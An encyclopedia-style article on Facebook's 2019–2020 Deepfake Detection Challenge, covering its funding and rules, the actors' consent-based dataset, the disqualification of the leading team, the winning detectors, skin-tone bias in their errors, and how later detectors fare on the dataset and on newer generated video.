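# The Deepfake Detection Challenge (2019–2020)

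## How the challenge was set up and run

The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) was a public contest to build software that tells face-swapped videos from real ones. Facebook funded the contest, which offered $1 million in prizes. Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data science competitions, hosted it from December 2019 to March 2020. The winner scored 65.18% on videos that no entrant had seen.

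The word "deepfake" comes from the name of a Reddit user, u/deepfakes, who opened a forum on 2 November 2017 for putting the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos, according to *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019). The forum's software used deep learning, in which a neural network with many layers learns a task from examples. Reddit removed the forum three months later, but people kept using the word and its meaning broadened. IEEE Spectrum, reporting on the contest's launch, described it as a catchall for manipulated video.

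*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, by Facebook's Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), defines a deepfake more narrowly, as a face-swapped video produced by a deep neural network. A "cheapfake" is a fake made with widely available software and no machine learning. In this contest, a detector was a program that took in a video and returned its estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the video was fake. The organisers did not keep strictly to their own definition, since some of their fakes came from a method that morphs one face onto another without machine learning. They also swapped the voices in some clips, but did not count a changed voice as a deepfake.

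### Why Facebook wanted a contest

In May 2019 a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread across Facebook after someone slowed it down so that she seemed to slur her words. The site Politics WatchDog posted the clip on 22 May, and within five days it had 2.8 million views, according to PolitiFact. YouTube took the video down, but Facebook left it up, a decision that Mother Jones' *Facebook has Shown 2.4 Million Users a Doctored Video of Nancy Pelosi* (2019) criticized. The clip was a cheapfake by the contest's definition, so a perfect deepfake detector would not have flagged it, but it showed how widely even a crude fake could spread. Reuters' *Facebook, Microsoft launch contest to detect deepfake videos* (2019) placed the contest in the context of pressure on social platforms before the November 2020 presidential election.

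Deepfakes were still rare in politics. Ajder and colleagues, who worked for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that made detection technology, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 in December 2018, and 96% of them were pornographic. In *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, Ajder told IEEE Spectrum that the team had not found one pornographic deepfake of a man. Deeptrace had a commercial interest in alarm about deepfakes, but its figures gave little support to fears about elections. The people harmed by deepfakes in 2019 were overwhelmingly women, most of them actresses and singers. One of the political cases in the survey involved only a suspected deepfake. In Gabon, critics of the government called a New Year's address by President Ali Bongo a deepfake, and soldiers cited its odd look when they attempted a coup a week later. Forensic analysts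 later found no sign of manipulation.

At the launch, Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, said that deepfakes had not yet posed a serious problem on the social network (Fortune, 2019). He said the same in June 2020 and explained that he wanted to be "prepared in advance", according to *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes* (Kahn, 2020). He also complained that researchers put a lot of effort into making fakes more realistic and almost none into catching them.

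Facebook chose a contest over an in-house project because it believed benchmarks had sped up progress in other fields. A benchmark is a common test on which researchers can compare their systems. In its announcement, Facebook (2019) credited ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with part of the revival of deep learning, and GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, with faster progress on language. It said deepfake detection had no comparable benchmark.

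Forensic experts can examine one important video closely, but they cannot review the hundreds of thousands that people upload every day. An automatic detector can, but it needs many fakes to learn from, and making them took a lot of computing time. The most common method needed a separate model for each pair of faces, and each model took about a day to train on one graphics processor (GPU). Dolhansky and colleagues also argued for an open contest because researchers who publish a dataset together with their own detector know how the fakes were made, which can bias the result. Outside entrants tested on hidden videos do not have that advantage.

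### Partners and money

Facebook committed more than $10 million, which paid for prizes, research collaborations and a new set of videos with consenting actors. Its researchers could enter but not win money. Their final submission had run-time problems and did not reach the final leaderboard.

Microsoft was a partner from the first day and had a seat on the committee that oversaw the contest, though Facebook's announcements list no separate funding or service from it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, joined in October 2019 and promised up to $1 million in computing credits over two years. Every participant could request at least $1,000 in credits, and promising entries could receive up to $10,000. AWS also planned to host the data and lent its own engineers as advisers.

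The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, universities, media and civil-society groups, governed the challenge. Its Steering Committee on AI and Media Integrity included Facebook, Microsoft and WITNESS, a human-rights group that works with video. By October it also included AWS and the New York Times. The committee later published advice on the contest and on access to detection tools.

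Academics from Cornell Tech, MIT, Oxford, UC Berkeley, Maryland and the University at Albany took part from the start. In its October update, Facebook (2019) added two academic advisers, Laura Leal-Taixé of the Technical University of Munich and Luisa Verdoliva of the University of Naples Federico II, and a technical adviser, Pietro Perona of Caltech, who also held a fellowship at AWS. The academics' main task was to comment on the dataset and the contest's design. Facebook's later timeline lists Munich and Naples among the founding partners, but neither appears in the September announcement.

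### From announcement to winners

Facebook announced the contest on 5 September 2019. On 21 October it released a preview dataset so that researchers could find faults before the full dataset came out. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues, 2019) describes about 5,000 clips of 66 people. The team made the fakes with two methods, whose details they kept from participants. The organisers held a working session at a computer-vision conference in Seoul at the end of October.

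The contest itself opened on 11 December at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, with more than 100,000 training clips. Only people who had accepted the licence and joined the challenge could download them. According to Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site* (2019), entrants could keep their models private, but anyone who wanted a prize had to release the work as open source. In January 2020, a month into the contest, Facebook announced its own rule on manipulated videos.

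Entries closed on 31 March 2020, and the organisers spent April and May running them on hidden footage. On 12 June Facebook named Selim Seferbekov, a machine learning engineer at the mapping company Mapbox, as the winner. The team All Faces Are Real had originally placed first but was disqualified, which set off an online backlash that Synced (2020) covered that weekend.

Seferbekov's prize was $500,000. The amounts for the other places come only from press coverage. Computing's *Facebook asks users for help in spotting deepfakes* put the second prize at $300,000 and the third at $100,000, which would leave $100,000 for the remaining winners.

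### How an entry earned its score

The GitHub user sazio (2020) posted a copy of Kaggle's instructions after the contest. A team first downloaded the training clips, each labeled REAL or FAKE, and then trained a detector on its own or rented machines. The training set was just over 470 gigabytes, too large for Kaggle's servers, so the AWS credits were useful. Teams could add up to one gigabyte of external data, including pre-trained models, if it was free and publicly available.

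The team then uploaded the trained detector and the code to run it to Kaggle, rather than a list of predictions, because entrants had no access to the test clips. Kaggle ran the code on the public test set of 4,000 hidden clips, with no internet connection and a limit of nine hours, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Each team had two attempts a day, and a crashed run counted as one. Kaggle gave no details about crashes, because entrants could have used error messages to learn about the hidden clips.

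Before the deadline, each team chose two final submissions. Kaggle passed their code to Facebook, which ran it on the private test set of 10,000 further clips, half of them from the internet. Each submission ran on a single V100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, and had 90 hours to process the whole set, or about 32 seconds per clip. Most submissions took less than four seconds per clip.

The score was log loss, which punishes a detector according to how little probability it put on the right answer. Let *p* be the detector's probability that a video is fake, and let *y* be 1 if the video really is fake and 0 if it is real. The penalty for that video is

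−[ *y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*) ]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Only one of the two terms ever counts: −ln *p* for a fake video and −ln(1 − *p*) for a real one. The final score is the average over all videos, and lower is better.

| Detector's probability of "fake" | Penalty if the video is fake | Penalty if the video is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
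| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.916 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The scoring penalized confident errors much more than it rewarded confident correct answers. A detector that gave a real video a 0.99 probability of being fake lost more, relative to a guess of 0.5, than it gained from six correct answers at 0.90. A detector that always answered 0.5 scored ln 2, or about 0.693, on any set of videos, so a useful entry had to score lower.

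Fakes made up 84% of the training clips but only half of the test clips. A detector that learned only the training proportion and answered 0.84 for every clip would have scored about 1.00, much worse than one that always answered 0.5. Hampel-Arias and Lomnitz, who entered for IQT Labs, explain in *DeepFake Detection Challenge* that they discarded most of the fakes and kept one for each real clip.

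The challenge ranked teams by log loss, although Facebook's researchers preferred a different measure for a working platform. Fewer than one uploaded video in a million may be a deepfake, so even an accurate detector would flag many more real videos than deepfakes. The researchers had designed a measure that weights these false alarms heavily, but its values were too small and too noisy for ranking teams.

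The contest's best-known figure, 65.18%, is probably a converted log loss. Facebook called it "accuracy" in *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) and "average precision" in *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020). Seferbekov's log loss was 0.42798, the score a detector would earn by giving the right answer a probability of 0.6518 for every video, since −ln 0.6518 is 0.428. Such a detector would classify every video correctly. If the figure is a converted log loss, it is not the share of videos that Seferbekov's detector classified correctly, although most readers took it to be.

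### How many people took part

Facebook reported 2,114 participants and 35,109 models. Dolhansky and colleagues give 2,114 as the number of teams, which is almost certainly right, because Albumentations' *Deepfake Detection Challenge*, a page by the makers of an image-processing library, lists 2,904 competitors in 2,114 teams. Packt's *Introducing the competition*, a textbook chapter, also gives 2,904 competitors but lists 2,265 teams and 8,951 submissions. Nobody has published an explanation for the extra 151 teams; Kaggle may have removed some from its standings. Such removals would not explain the much larger gap between 8,951 submissions and 35,109 models. The larger figure may include failed runs, which is plausible because crashes were common enough to need their own rule. Kahn's figure of "more than 3,500" detection systems looks like a slip for 35,000.

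Many of these entries were no better than guesses. Dolhansky and colleagues found that 60% of submissions had a log loss of 0.69 or lower on the private test set, while Hampel-Arias and Lomnitz wrote that only about 40% beat chance. Both could be true if many submissions scored almost exactly 0.693, the score for giving every video a 0.5 probability of being fake. Dolhansky and colleagues did describe many submissions as "simply random".

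## Consent: the actors' dataset and the disqualified top team

The team that led the contest's preliminary ranking lost its place in a dispute over permission to use pictures of people. Using a video of someone can require up to three permissions, which the contest's rules did not clearly separate. The first is a copyright licence to copy and reuse the footage, which comes from whoever owns the recording, often the person who uploaded it. The second is consent to appear in a dataset, which comes from the person on screen, who may own no rights in the recording. The third is consent to have their face altered, which also comes from the person on screen. Someone who is happy for researchers to study their face may still object to seeing it on another body.

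### Consent in earlier datasets

Researchers had built most earlier deepfake datasets without asking the people in them for consent. The footage in FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF and UADFV, three widely used collections, came from YouTube, and Dolhansky and colleagues counted no consenting participants in any of them. Even an uploader who had licensed a video for reuse could not consent to a face swap on behalf of a stranger in it.

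A face swap involves a "source", who supplies the face, and a "target", the person in the video who receives it. DeeperForensics-1.0, a dataset from 2020, had 100 consenting participants, but according to Dolhansky and colleagues, all of its target videos came from the internet. Google had avoided this problem in a smaller dataset by hiring 28 actors.

Facebook also hired actors for both roles. They agreed to be filmed, to appear in a machine-learning dataset and to let software manipulate their faces. Dolhansky and colleagues present the October 2019 preview as a response to public criticism of datasets that included people without their consent. For the preview, the actors filmed themselves answering set questions and chose their own backgrounds. About 74% were women and 68% were white. Dolhansky and colleagues promised to improve the balance in the full dataset.

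### The recordings and the finished clips

For the full dataset, Facebook collected 48,190 videos from 3,426 paid actors, totaling about 38 days of footage and more than 25 terabytes. The actors were filmed indoors and outdoors without professional lighting or make-up, because the victim of a harmful deepfake may be a private person rather than a politician. Only 960 of them appear in the finished clips, which Facebook attributed to limits on time and computing power.

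The organisers gave each set its own actors, so that a detector could not score well by remembering faces from training.

| Set | Clips | People | Fake clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 119,154 | 486 | 100,000 (83.9%) |
| Public test set | 4,000 | 214 | 2,000 (50%) |
| Private test set, actors | 5,000 | 260 | 2,500 (50%) |
| Private test set, internet | 5,000 | not published | 2,500 (50%) |

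Facebook's published totals of 128,154 clips and 104,500 fakes match the first three rows exactly, so they leave out the internet clips. Facebook did not release those clips with the rest of the dataset, but it said the private test set included added makeup tutorials, paintings and other material that might confuse a detector.

The training clips had no added distortions, but about 79% of the test clips did. Roughly 70% had ordinary changes such as blurring, rotation, added noise, lower resolution or a different frame rate. About 30% had something laid over the picture, such as moving text, shapes or other people's faces. In the private test set, the organisers also used greyscale and two social-media filters, a dog mask and a flower crown. Detectors performed worse on the flower crown than on any other overlay, although it covers only part of the forehead. They performed fairly well on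 the dog mask, which hides the nose and mouth.

### How Facebook made the fakes

Most of the fakes came from a deepfake autoencoder, the kind of model behind most public deepfakes. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. To put Ben's face into a video of Anna, Facebook's researchers would have worked as follows:

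1. They cropped and aligned face images from videos of both people.
2. They trained a single encoder on both faces, so that it learned what the two had in common, such as pose and lighting.
3. They trained one decoder to rebuild only Anna's face and another to rebuild only Ben's.
4. They ran each frame of Anna's video through the shared encoder and then through Ben's decoder. The result was Ben's face with Anna's pose and lighting.
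5. They pasted the new face into the original frame and blended only a thin strip around its edge. Blending the whole face often produced an average of the two people.

The pasted area included the forehead, because many public tools stop at the eyebrows and can leave a face with two pairs of them.

Each pair of people needed its own model, so computing time rose steeply with the number of people. The researchers first chose 857 people for the training set, which made 857 × 856 ÷ 2 = 366,796 possible pairs. At one GPU-day per pair, training all the models would have taken about 1,000 GPU-years. The researchers instead paired people who looked alike, which also tended to produce better swaps, and trained 6,683 models. That took 18 GPU-years, or a little over eight days if 800 GPUs ran without a break.

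The other face-swapping methods did not need a full model for each pair:

- The morphable mask bent the source's face to fit the target's features and kept the target's own eyes and mouth. It could look convincing in a single frame but was obvious in a moving video.
- Neural Talking Heads generated a speaking face from a handful of pictures of a person, though it tended to give everyone similar eyes.
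- FSGAN could swap new faces after brief extra training and coped well with turned heads, but it struggled to keep skin tone even in dark scenes.
- StyleGAN rebuilt the face separately in every frame and gave the worst results, often with eyes that looked in different directions.

Neural Talking Heads, FSGAN and StyleGAN all use generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. StyleGAN fakes appeared only in the public test set, so they affected the leaderboard during the contest but not the final ranking.

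### What counted as a fake

The organisers labelled the morphable mask's output FAKE, even though it fell outside their definition of a deepfake. It was not clearly a cheapfake either, because the software was custom-built rather than widely available.

The dataset's creators chose clips for voice swaps without regard to whether the face was real, so a clip with a real face and an artificial voice was labeled REAL. At the launch, Facebook had said that the labels showed whether videos "were manipulated with AI", which would naturally include a computer-generated voice. An entrant whose detector recognized the artificial voice and confidently called the clip fake would have received a heavy penalty.

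In practice, FAKE meant that somebody had swapped the face, by any method. Adding a dog mask to a real clip also changed the face, but the clip still counted as real. This rule was workable for a contest about face swaps, but it made Facebook's description of the dataset misleading. Facebook advertises "eight facial modification algorithms", but the dataset paper lists eight only if you count the voice swaps, a sharpening step and two sizes of the same autoencoder.

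### The disqualification of All Faces Are Real

All Faces Are Real had supplemented the actors' clips with faces from two outside sources. One was a set of images the team had collected by hand from YouTube videos under a CC-BY licence, which lets anyone reuse a work, even commercially, if they credit its creator. The other was Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public collection of portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

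Most of what is known about the dispute comes from Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner*, which quotes the team's statement and the rules. The external-data rule required outside data to be free for all participants, and teams had to post access to it on the contest's forum before the entry deadline. The team said that it had met both conditions, but that Facebook and Kaggle then found it in breach of the separate rules on winners' documentation and asked for further permissions or licences from the individuals in the outside data.

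Facebook announced that the top two teams in the preliminary standings had used external data that the rules did not allow. According to the team All Faces Are Real, Facebook felt that some of the team's data "clearly appears to infringe third party rights", but did not specify which data. The team replied that it did not have written permission from each person in the public collections it had used and could not find out who they were. It denied knowingly breaking any rule and asked why Kaggle had never explained that the documentation rules also applied to external data.

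Other entrants had anticipated the problem. Selim Seferbekov, who eventually won first prize, had asked on the forum how the organisers would check that external data complied with the rules. His separate question about YouTube videos went unanswered for three months.

Bojan Tunguz, a data scientist at Nvidia, accused Facebook of bullying Kaggle into "semi-disqualifying" the rightful winners. Gábor Fodor, who held Kaggle's top rank of Grandmaster, called the decision "fishy" and said it undermined competitors' trust. In *Kaggle DFDC Failure*, a post on the forum of the machine-learning course fast.ai, one practitioner complained that no reasonable person could have followed such ambiguous rules. The team could expect little compensation, because the rules limited any claim to out-of-pocket costs of at most $10.

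Synced's report contains no response from Kaggle, and neither Synced nor Facebook named the other team that lost its place. Facebook's final leaderboard still lists All Faces Are Real in seventh place with a log loss of 0.445315. This is probably not the score of the entry that led the preliminary ranking, which should have been better than Seferbekov's 0.42798. The organisers may have rejected one of the team's two final submissions and kept the other, which would also explain why people called it a "semi-disqualification". Nobody involved has publicly confirmed this.

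### Whether the decision was fair

Facebook had a good reason to ask for permission from the people in the outside data. It had paid thousands of actors so that nobody would appear in the dataset unwillingly, and a winner who added strangers' faces would have undone part of that work. The winners also had to publish their models, so anyone could have used what a model had learned from those faces. A CC-BY licence was not enough, because it gave permission to use the recording without showing that the people in it had agreed.

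However, Facebook did not hold its own test set to the same standard. It has not said that the people in the internet clips agreed to take part, and the makers of the deepfakes among those clips are unlikely to have asked them. Facebook could defend the difference because testing detectors on unreleased clips intrudes less than training a public model on them, but it still asked entrants to show more than it had shown for its own clips.

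The organisers are harder to defend on whether they gave fair warning. The external-data rule, as Synced quotes it, covered cost and access but did not mention the people in the pictures. All Faces Are Real could have read the documentation rules before entering, but other teams also assumed they could use public face collections. IQT's *DeepFake Detection Challenge Pt II* describes how the IQT Labs team used thumbnails from the same Flickr collection.

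The organisers seem to have thought that YouTube footage was off limits. They put the logos of deepfake YouTube channels on some real clips in the private test set to catch detectors that had learned too much from YouTube data. Dolhansky and colleagues explain that the contest's rules did not allow such data. If that was the organisers' view, they could have given Seferbekov a short answer to his question.

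A clear rule would have been simple to write. Facebook's next contest, the Hateful Memes Challenge, had recently launched on the competition site DrivenData when the company announced the deepfake results. Its rules allowed external data only if entrants had all the necessary rights and permissions, and top teams would have to certify this in writing or face disqualification. The deepfake challenge's requirement for consent was reasonable, but the organisers should have stated it just as plainly while teams could still change their training data.

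### A second use for the actors' footage

In June 2020 Facebook planned to release the actors' original recordings by the end of the year. Most of them came out in April 2021 as Casual Conversations, a dataset for checking whether AI systems work equally well for different groups of people. It contains 45,186 videos of 3,011 people. Facebook AI's *Shedding light on fairness in AI with a new data set* (2021) confirms that the company made these recordings for the deepfake challenge.

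Participants in Facebook AI's *Casual Conversations dataset* stated their own age and gender, and eight raters judged their skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very pale) to type VI (very dark). Users may test their systems against these labels but may not train on them. Participants can have their videos removed by writing to an address provided with the dataset. The people in All Faces Are Real's outside data had no comparable arrangement with the team, which could not identify them.

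In *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021), Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues used the new labels to re-examine the contest's five winning detectors. They matched 4,945 clips from the private test set, nearly all of the half featuring actors, to people in Casual Conversations. The table gives each detector's log loss (lower is better) by skin type.

| Detector | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
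| Selim Seferbekov | 0.147 | 0.180 | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.208 | 0.265 |
| WM | 0.110 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.146 | 0.183 | 0.202 |
| NTechLab | 0.142 | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.099 | 0.176 | 0.209 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.143 | 0.179 | 0.204 | 0.144 | 0.177 | 0.209 |
| The Medics | 0.164 | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.189 | 0.202 | 0.219 |

All five detectors did worse on the darkest skin than on the palest, and Seferbekov's log loss was 80% higher. But the scores did not worsen steadily from one skin type to the next. Every detector did better on type IV than on types II and III, and The Medics did worst on type III. Even Seferbekov's log loss of 0.265 was far better than the 0.693 from guessing 50% every time.

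The false alarms are clearer evidence of bias. People with skin types V and VI made up about a third of the participants in Casual Conversations but appeared in 42% to 50% of the real videos that each detector wrongly called fake. On a social platform, such errors would cast doubt on genuine footage of darker-skinned people more often than on genuine footage of others. Hazirbas and colleagues suggest that the training data may have been less balanced than the clips they tested, and note that entrants had no skin-tone labels to check their detectors against.

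The Fitzpatrick scale is rough because three of its six types cover white skin and only one covers black skin. The recordings also came from only five US cities. *The Casual Conversations V2 Dataset* (2023) describes a broader successor, with 5,567 paid participants in seven countries. The gap between skin tones has persisted since the contest. According to AlphaGalileo's *Fairness or folly?*, a press release about a 2025 NeurIPS competition, fake-face detectors still misclassified darker-skinned people more often.

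## Generalization: how the winning detectors did on unseen videos

A detector generalizes if it works on videos unlike the ones in its training data. A new video may show an unfamiliar person, be made with an unfamiliar forging method, or contain a different kind of footage. A detector that works on new people may still fail on a new method, so a test score means little unless you know which of these changes the test contained. The table is based on Dolhansky and colleagues' description of the test sets.

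| Test clips | People | Forging methods | Footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test set | All new | One new method, StyleGAN | Actors, as in training, with distortions added to most clips |
| Private test set, actors | All new | None new | Actors, with some distortions that the public set lacked |
| Private test set, internet | Almost certainly new | Whatever the clips' makers used | New |

The actors' half of the private test set mainly tested detectors on new people and new distortions. In the internet half, the people, methods and footage all changed at once, so a poor score there does not show which change caused it.

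### How the winning systems worked

Selim Seferbekov's detector judged a video from still frames:

1. It took a sample of frames and located the faces in them with MTCNN, a widely used face-finding network.
2. It ran each face through EfficientNet-B7, an image-recognition network that Seferbekov had trained further on the contest's clips, and got a score for how likely the face was to be fake.
3. It combined the scores of all the frames into one probability for the video.

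During training, Seferbekov hid parts of the faces, so the network had to learn more than one sign of a fake. A network trained only on whole faces can depend on a single flaw, such as a badly drawn mouth, and then miss fakes that lack it.

The other four winners built on similar ideas. WM used Xception, another image network, with a method called WS-DAN, which finds the parts of a face that matter most to the decision and emphasizes or hides them. NTechLab combined several EfficientNets and trained them with "mixup", which blends two training images and their labels. Facebook describes one version in which entrants blended a real face with a fake one and trained the network to estimate the proportions. Eighteen Years Old combined networks that looked at single frames with one that looked at video, and tuned how it merged their scores to suit the contest's data. The Medics used seven models,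 three of which processed several frames together, so they could detect unnatural movement.

Facebook wrote that all the winners used EfficientNet. Dolhansky and colleagues mention it for only three of the five winners and say WM used Xception. Both accounts would be right if WM also used an EfficientNet that the paper's one-sentence summary of its entry left out.

None of the top systems used traditional forensic techniques, such as checking for the noise pattern a camera's sensor leaves in its pictures. Facebook thought these techniques either did not help with this task or were not widely used by the entrants.

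### The scores

Facebook reported 82.56% for the best entry on the public test set and 65.18% for Seferbekov on the private one. These scores come from different systems, so the gap does not measure how much any one detector got worse. Seferbekov ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and WM ranked 37th.

| Team | Public rank | Log loss, whole private set | Actors' clips | Internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
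| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.4279 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 |
| WM | 37 | 0.4284 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 |
| NTechLab | 6 | 0.4345 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.4347 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.4371 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 |

Seferbekov won the contest because of his system's score on the internet clips, though it was only slightly better than guessing, which gives a log loss of 0.693. On the actors' clips, his system ranked fourth of the five winners. NTechLab's system had the best score of the five on the actors' clips but did worse than guessing on the internet clips.

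The 65.18% figure is probably a converted log loss and does not appear in Dolhansky and colleagues' paper. Converting Seferbekov's two partial scores the same way gives 82.0% on actors and 51.7% on internet clips. If the public set's 82.56% is also a converted log loss, the winner did about as well on new actors as the best entry did on the public set, and nearly all of the apparent drop came from the internet footage.

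One of Facebook's labels for the figure, "average precision", is probably wrong. Precision is the share of flagged videos that are fake, and average precision summarizes it over every threshold for flagging. Guessing gives about 0.5 on a set that is half fake. The best entries reached an average precision of 0.753 on the internet clips alone and did much better on the actors' clips, so 0.65 for the two together would be surprisingly low.

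### Two readings of the result

Dolhansky and colleagues concluded that a detector trained on the contest's data can generalize to real deepfakes. Besides the average precision of 0.753, they cite an AUC of 0.734 on the internet clips, which means the detector rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video about 73% of the time. They also found that entries that did well on the actors' clips tended to do well on the internet clips. The five winners don't follow that pattern, but they are a poor test of it, because a team that did poorly on one half of the test could win only by doing well on the other.

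Facebook stressed the failure in its announcement, calling deepfake detection "still very much an unsolved problem". This is compatible with the more favorable reading, and the abstract of the dataset paper includes both. An AUC of 0.734 alongside a log loss close to that of guessing suggests that the detectors often scored fake videos higher than real ones, but were far too confident when they were wrong.

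The organisers made the test hard on purpose, and ID R&D, whose team came eighth, argued that it was unusually harsh. But distortion alone cannot explain scores of 0.66 and above on the internet clips, because the actors' clips also had plenty of distortions and the winners still scored between 0.17 and 0.22 on them.

The test was also lenient in one respect, because half of its clips were fake, while deepfakes are rare on a real platform. The measure that Dolhansky and colleagues designed to allow for this is weighted precision:

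wP = TP / (TP + α·FP)

TP is the number of fakes the detector flags, and FP is the number of real videos it flags. The weight α is the number of real videos per fake in ordinary traffic, divided by the same ratio in the test set.

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 test videos, 650 fake and 350 real. Its ordinary precision is 65%. With α = 100, the value Dolhansky and colleagues used in their illustration, its weighted precision is 650 ÷ (650 + 35,000), or 1.8%. For a test set that is half fake, α = 100 corresponds to one fake for every 100 real videos. If only one video in a million were fake, fewer than two in every million flags would be correct.

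With a stricter threshold, a detector's flags are more reliable, but it misses most fakes. When Seferbekov's detector was set to catch only a tenth of the fakes among the internet clips, 98% of its flags were correct. With α = 100, even that figure falls to about 33%.

### People and the winning model

Contest entries could not use human judgement. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021; published in PNAS in 2022) compared Seferbekov's model with 15,016 people in two online experiments.

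In the first experiment, people saw a deepfake next to the original video and picked the fake. Of the 882 people who judged at least ten pairs, 82% scored higher than the model, which scored 65%. The comparison favours the people because they could see the original and their clips came from the contest's training set, while the model was scored on single clips that included the difficult internet footage.

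The second experiment was fairer because people and the model judged the same 50 clips one at a time. Half the clips were fake, and participants knew this. They used a slider to show how confident they were that each clip was real or fake.

| Judge | Clips judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Paid participants, individually | 66% |
| Website visitors, individually | 69% |
| Winning model | 80% |
| Paid participants, answers averaged for each clip | 76% |
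| Website visitors, answers averaged for each clip | 80% |
| Visitors who saw at least ten clips, answers averaged | 86% |

The model did better than most individuals and about as well as a crowd. The model and the paid participants each recognized about three-quarters of the real clips, but the model caught 84% of the fakes, compared with 57% for the participants.

Groh and colleagues note that the model scored 80% on the sample, well above its 65% on the full test. The likely reason is that Facebook had released only actors' clips, so the sample left out the internet footage on which the model did worst.

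The model also failed on two deepfakes that Groh and colleagues added from outside the contest, one of Kim Jong-un and one of Vladimir Putin. It gave them a 2% and an 8% chance of being fake, respectively. The videos' makers had altered the lip movements instead of swapping the face, a method the model had not learned to detect. Most participants did better than the model on these videos, perhaps because they could consider whether either leader would say such things in English.

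Participants could change their answers after seeing the model's estimate. Seeing the estimate raised the paid participants' accuracy on the contest's clips from 66% to 73%. But it lowered accuracy from 56% to 34% on the Kim deepfake and from 70% to 55% on the Putin deepfake. Showing moderators a detector's score could therefore make them worse at judging unfamiliar kinds of fakes.

Other studies also found that people and programs make different mistakes. In *Deepfake detection* (2020), which used 120 of the contest's videos, two detectors trained on other datasets struggled with fakes that people found very easy to spot. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and programs on photographs and videos. According to the University of Florida (2026), the programs identified fake faces in photographs with up to 97% accuracy but performed at chance on videos, where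 people did better.

### The dataset as a later benchmark

Researchers still use the contest's clips to test generalization. They usually train a detector on FaceForensics++, the older collection of altered YouTube videos, then test it on the DFDC without further training. *AdaForensics* (2026) and *Revisiting Cross-Reconstruction for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) both include the DFDC among their test sets.

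In *DBCF*, Gu, He and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure with a detector that combines two large pretrained image models, one better at the overall content of a picture and the other at fine local detail. Its AUC on the DFDC was 78.02% for single frames and 80.9% for whole videos. In the same comparison, a 2019 detector based on Xception scored 70.77% for single frames, about seven percentage points lower. The DFDC was the hardest of the three datasets in the comparison, which Gu and colleagues attribute to its variety of people, settings and forging methods.

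In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) report a much higher AUC on the DFDC, 0.947, for a video detector from their own company, BitMind. The best earlier result they cite, from a detector trained on FaceForensics++, was 0.843. BitMind trains on a constantly refreshed supply of fakes from an open competition, and the company checked the test clips for near-copies of its training data. Its separate image detector scored only 0.674 on single frames from the DFDC.

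None of these figures shows an improvement on the contest's 65.18%. AUC measures only whether a detector ranks fakes above real videos, so it does not penalize overconfidence as log loss does. The later detectors were not trained on the contest's clips, which makes their task harder, but they were also not tested on the unreleased internet half of the private test set. The winning model's AUC on Groh and colleagues' 50 clips was 0.957, which roughly indicates how much easier the actors' clips are for a detector trained on similar ones.

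### Tests on newer fakes

A good score on the DFDC is no longer a good indication of how well a detector will handle the fakes people encounter. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) collected 45 hours of video, along with audio and images, that people flagged as possible fakes during 2024. Most of this material came from social media or users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service.

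GenConViT, an open-source video detector, had an average AUC of 0.96 on four older datasets, including the DFDC, but only 0.63 on the 2024 videos. Two other open-source detectors fell from 0.87 and 0.95 to about 0.5, the level of random guessing. Chandra and colleagues report an average fall of 50% for video, but the figures in their table give an average of about 41%. The best commercial video detector classified 78% of the videos correctly, below the 90% or more that they estimate for trained human analysts.

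People tended to submit videos they could not judge for themselves, so the collection is probably harder than a random sample of online video. Still, outdated training data explains much of the drop. When Chandra and colleagues trained GenConViT further on 60% of their collection, its AUC on the rest rose to 0.82. Miyachi and Uys report the same AUC for BitMind's product on the 2024 videos. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of real videos, the product caught only 24% of the fakes.

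By 2026, many fakes no longer involved a face swap, because software could generate the whole scene. The contest's definition of a deepfake does not cover such videos. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov et al., 2026) tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++ on generated clips of people speaking in public. Their AUCs ranged from 44.0% to 69.7%. One detector that scored 94.3% on a recent collection of face fakes fell to 49.8% on the generated clips. People did little better, recognizing 52.6% of the generated clips as fake and 76.0% of the real ones as real.

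*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports similar failures on generated footage of crises. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real videos, seven detectors caught an average of 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator, compared with the 5% that flagging videos at random at the same rate would catch.

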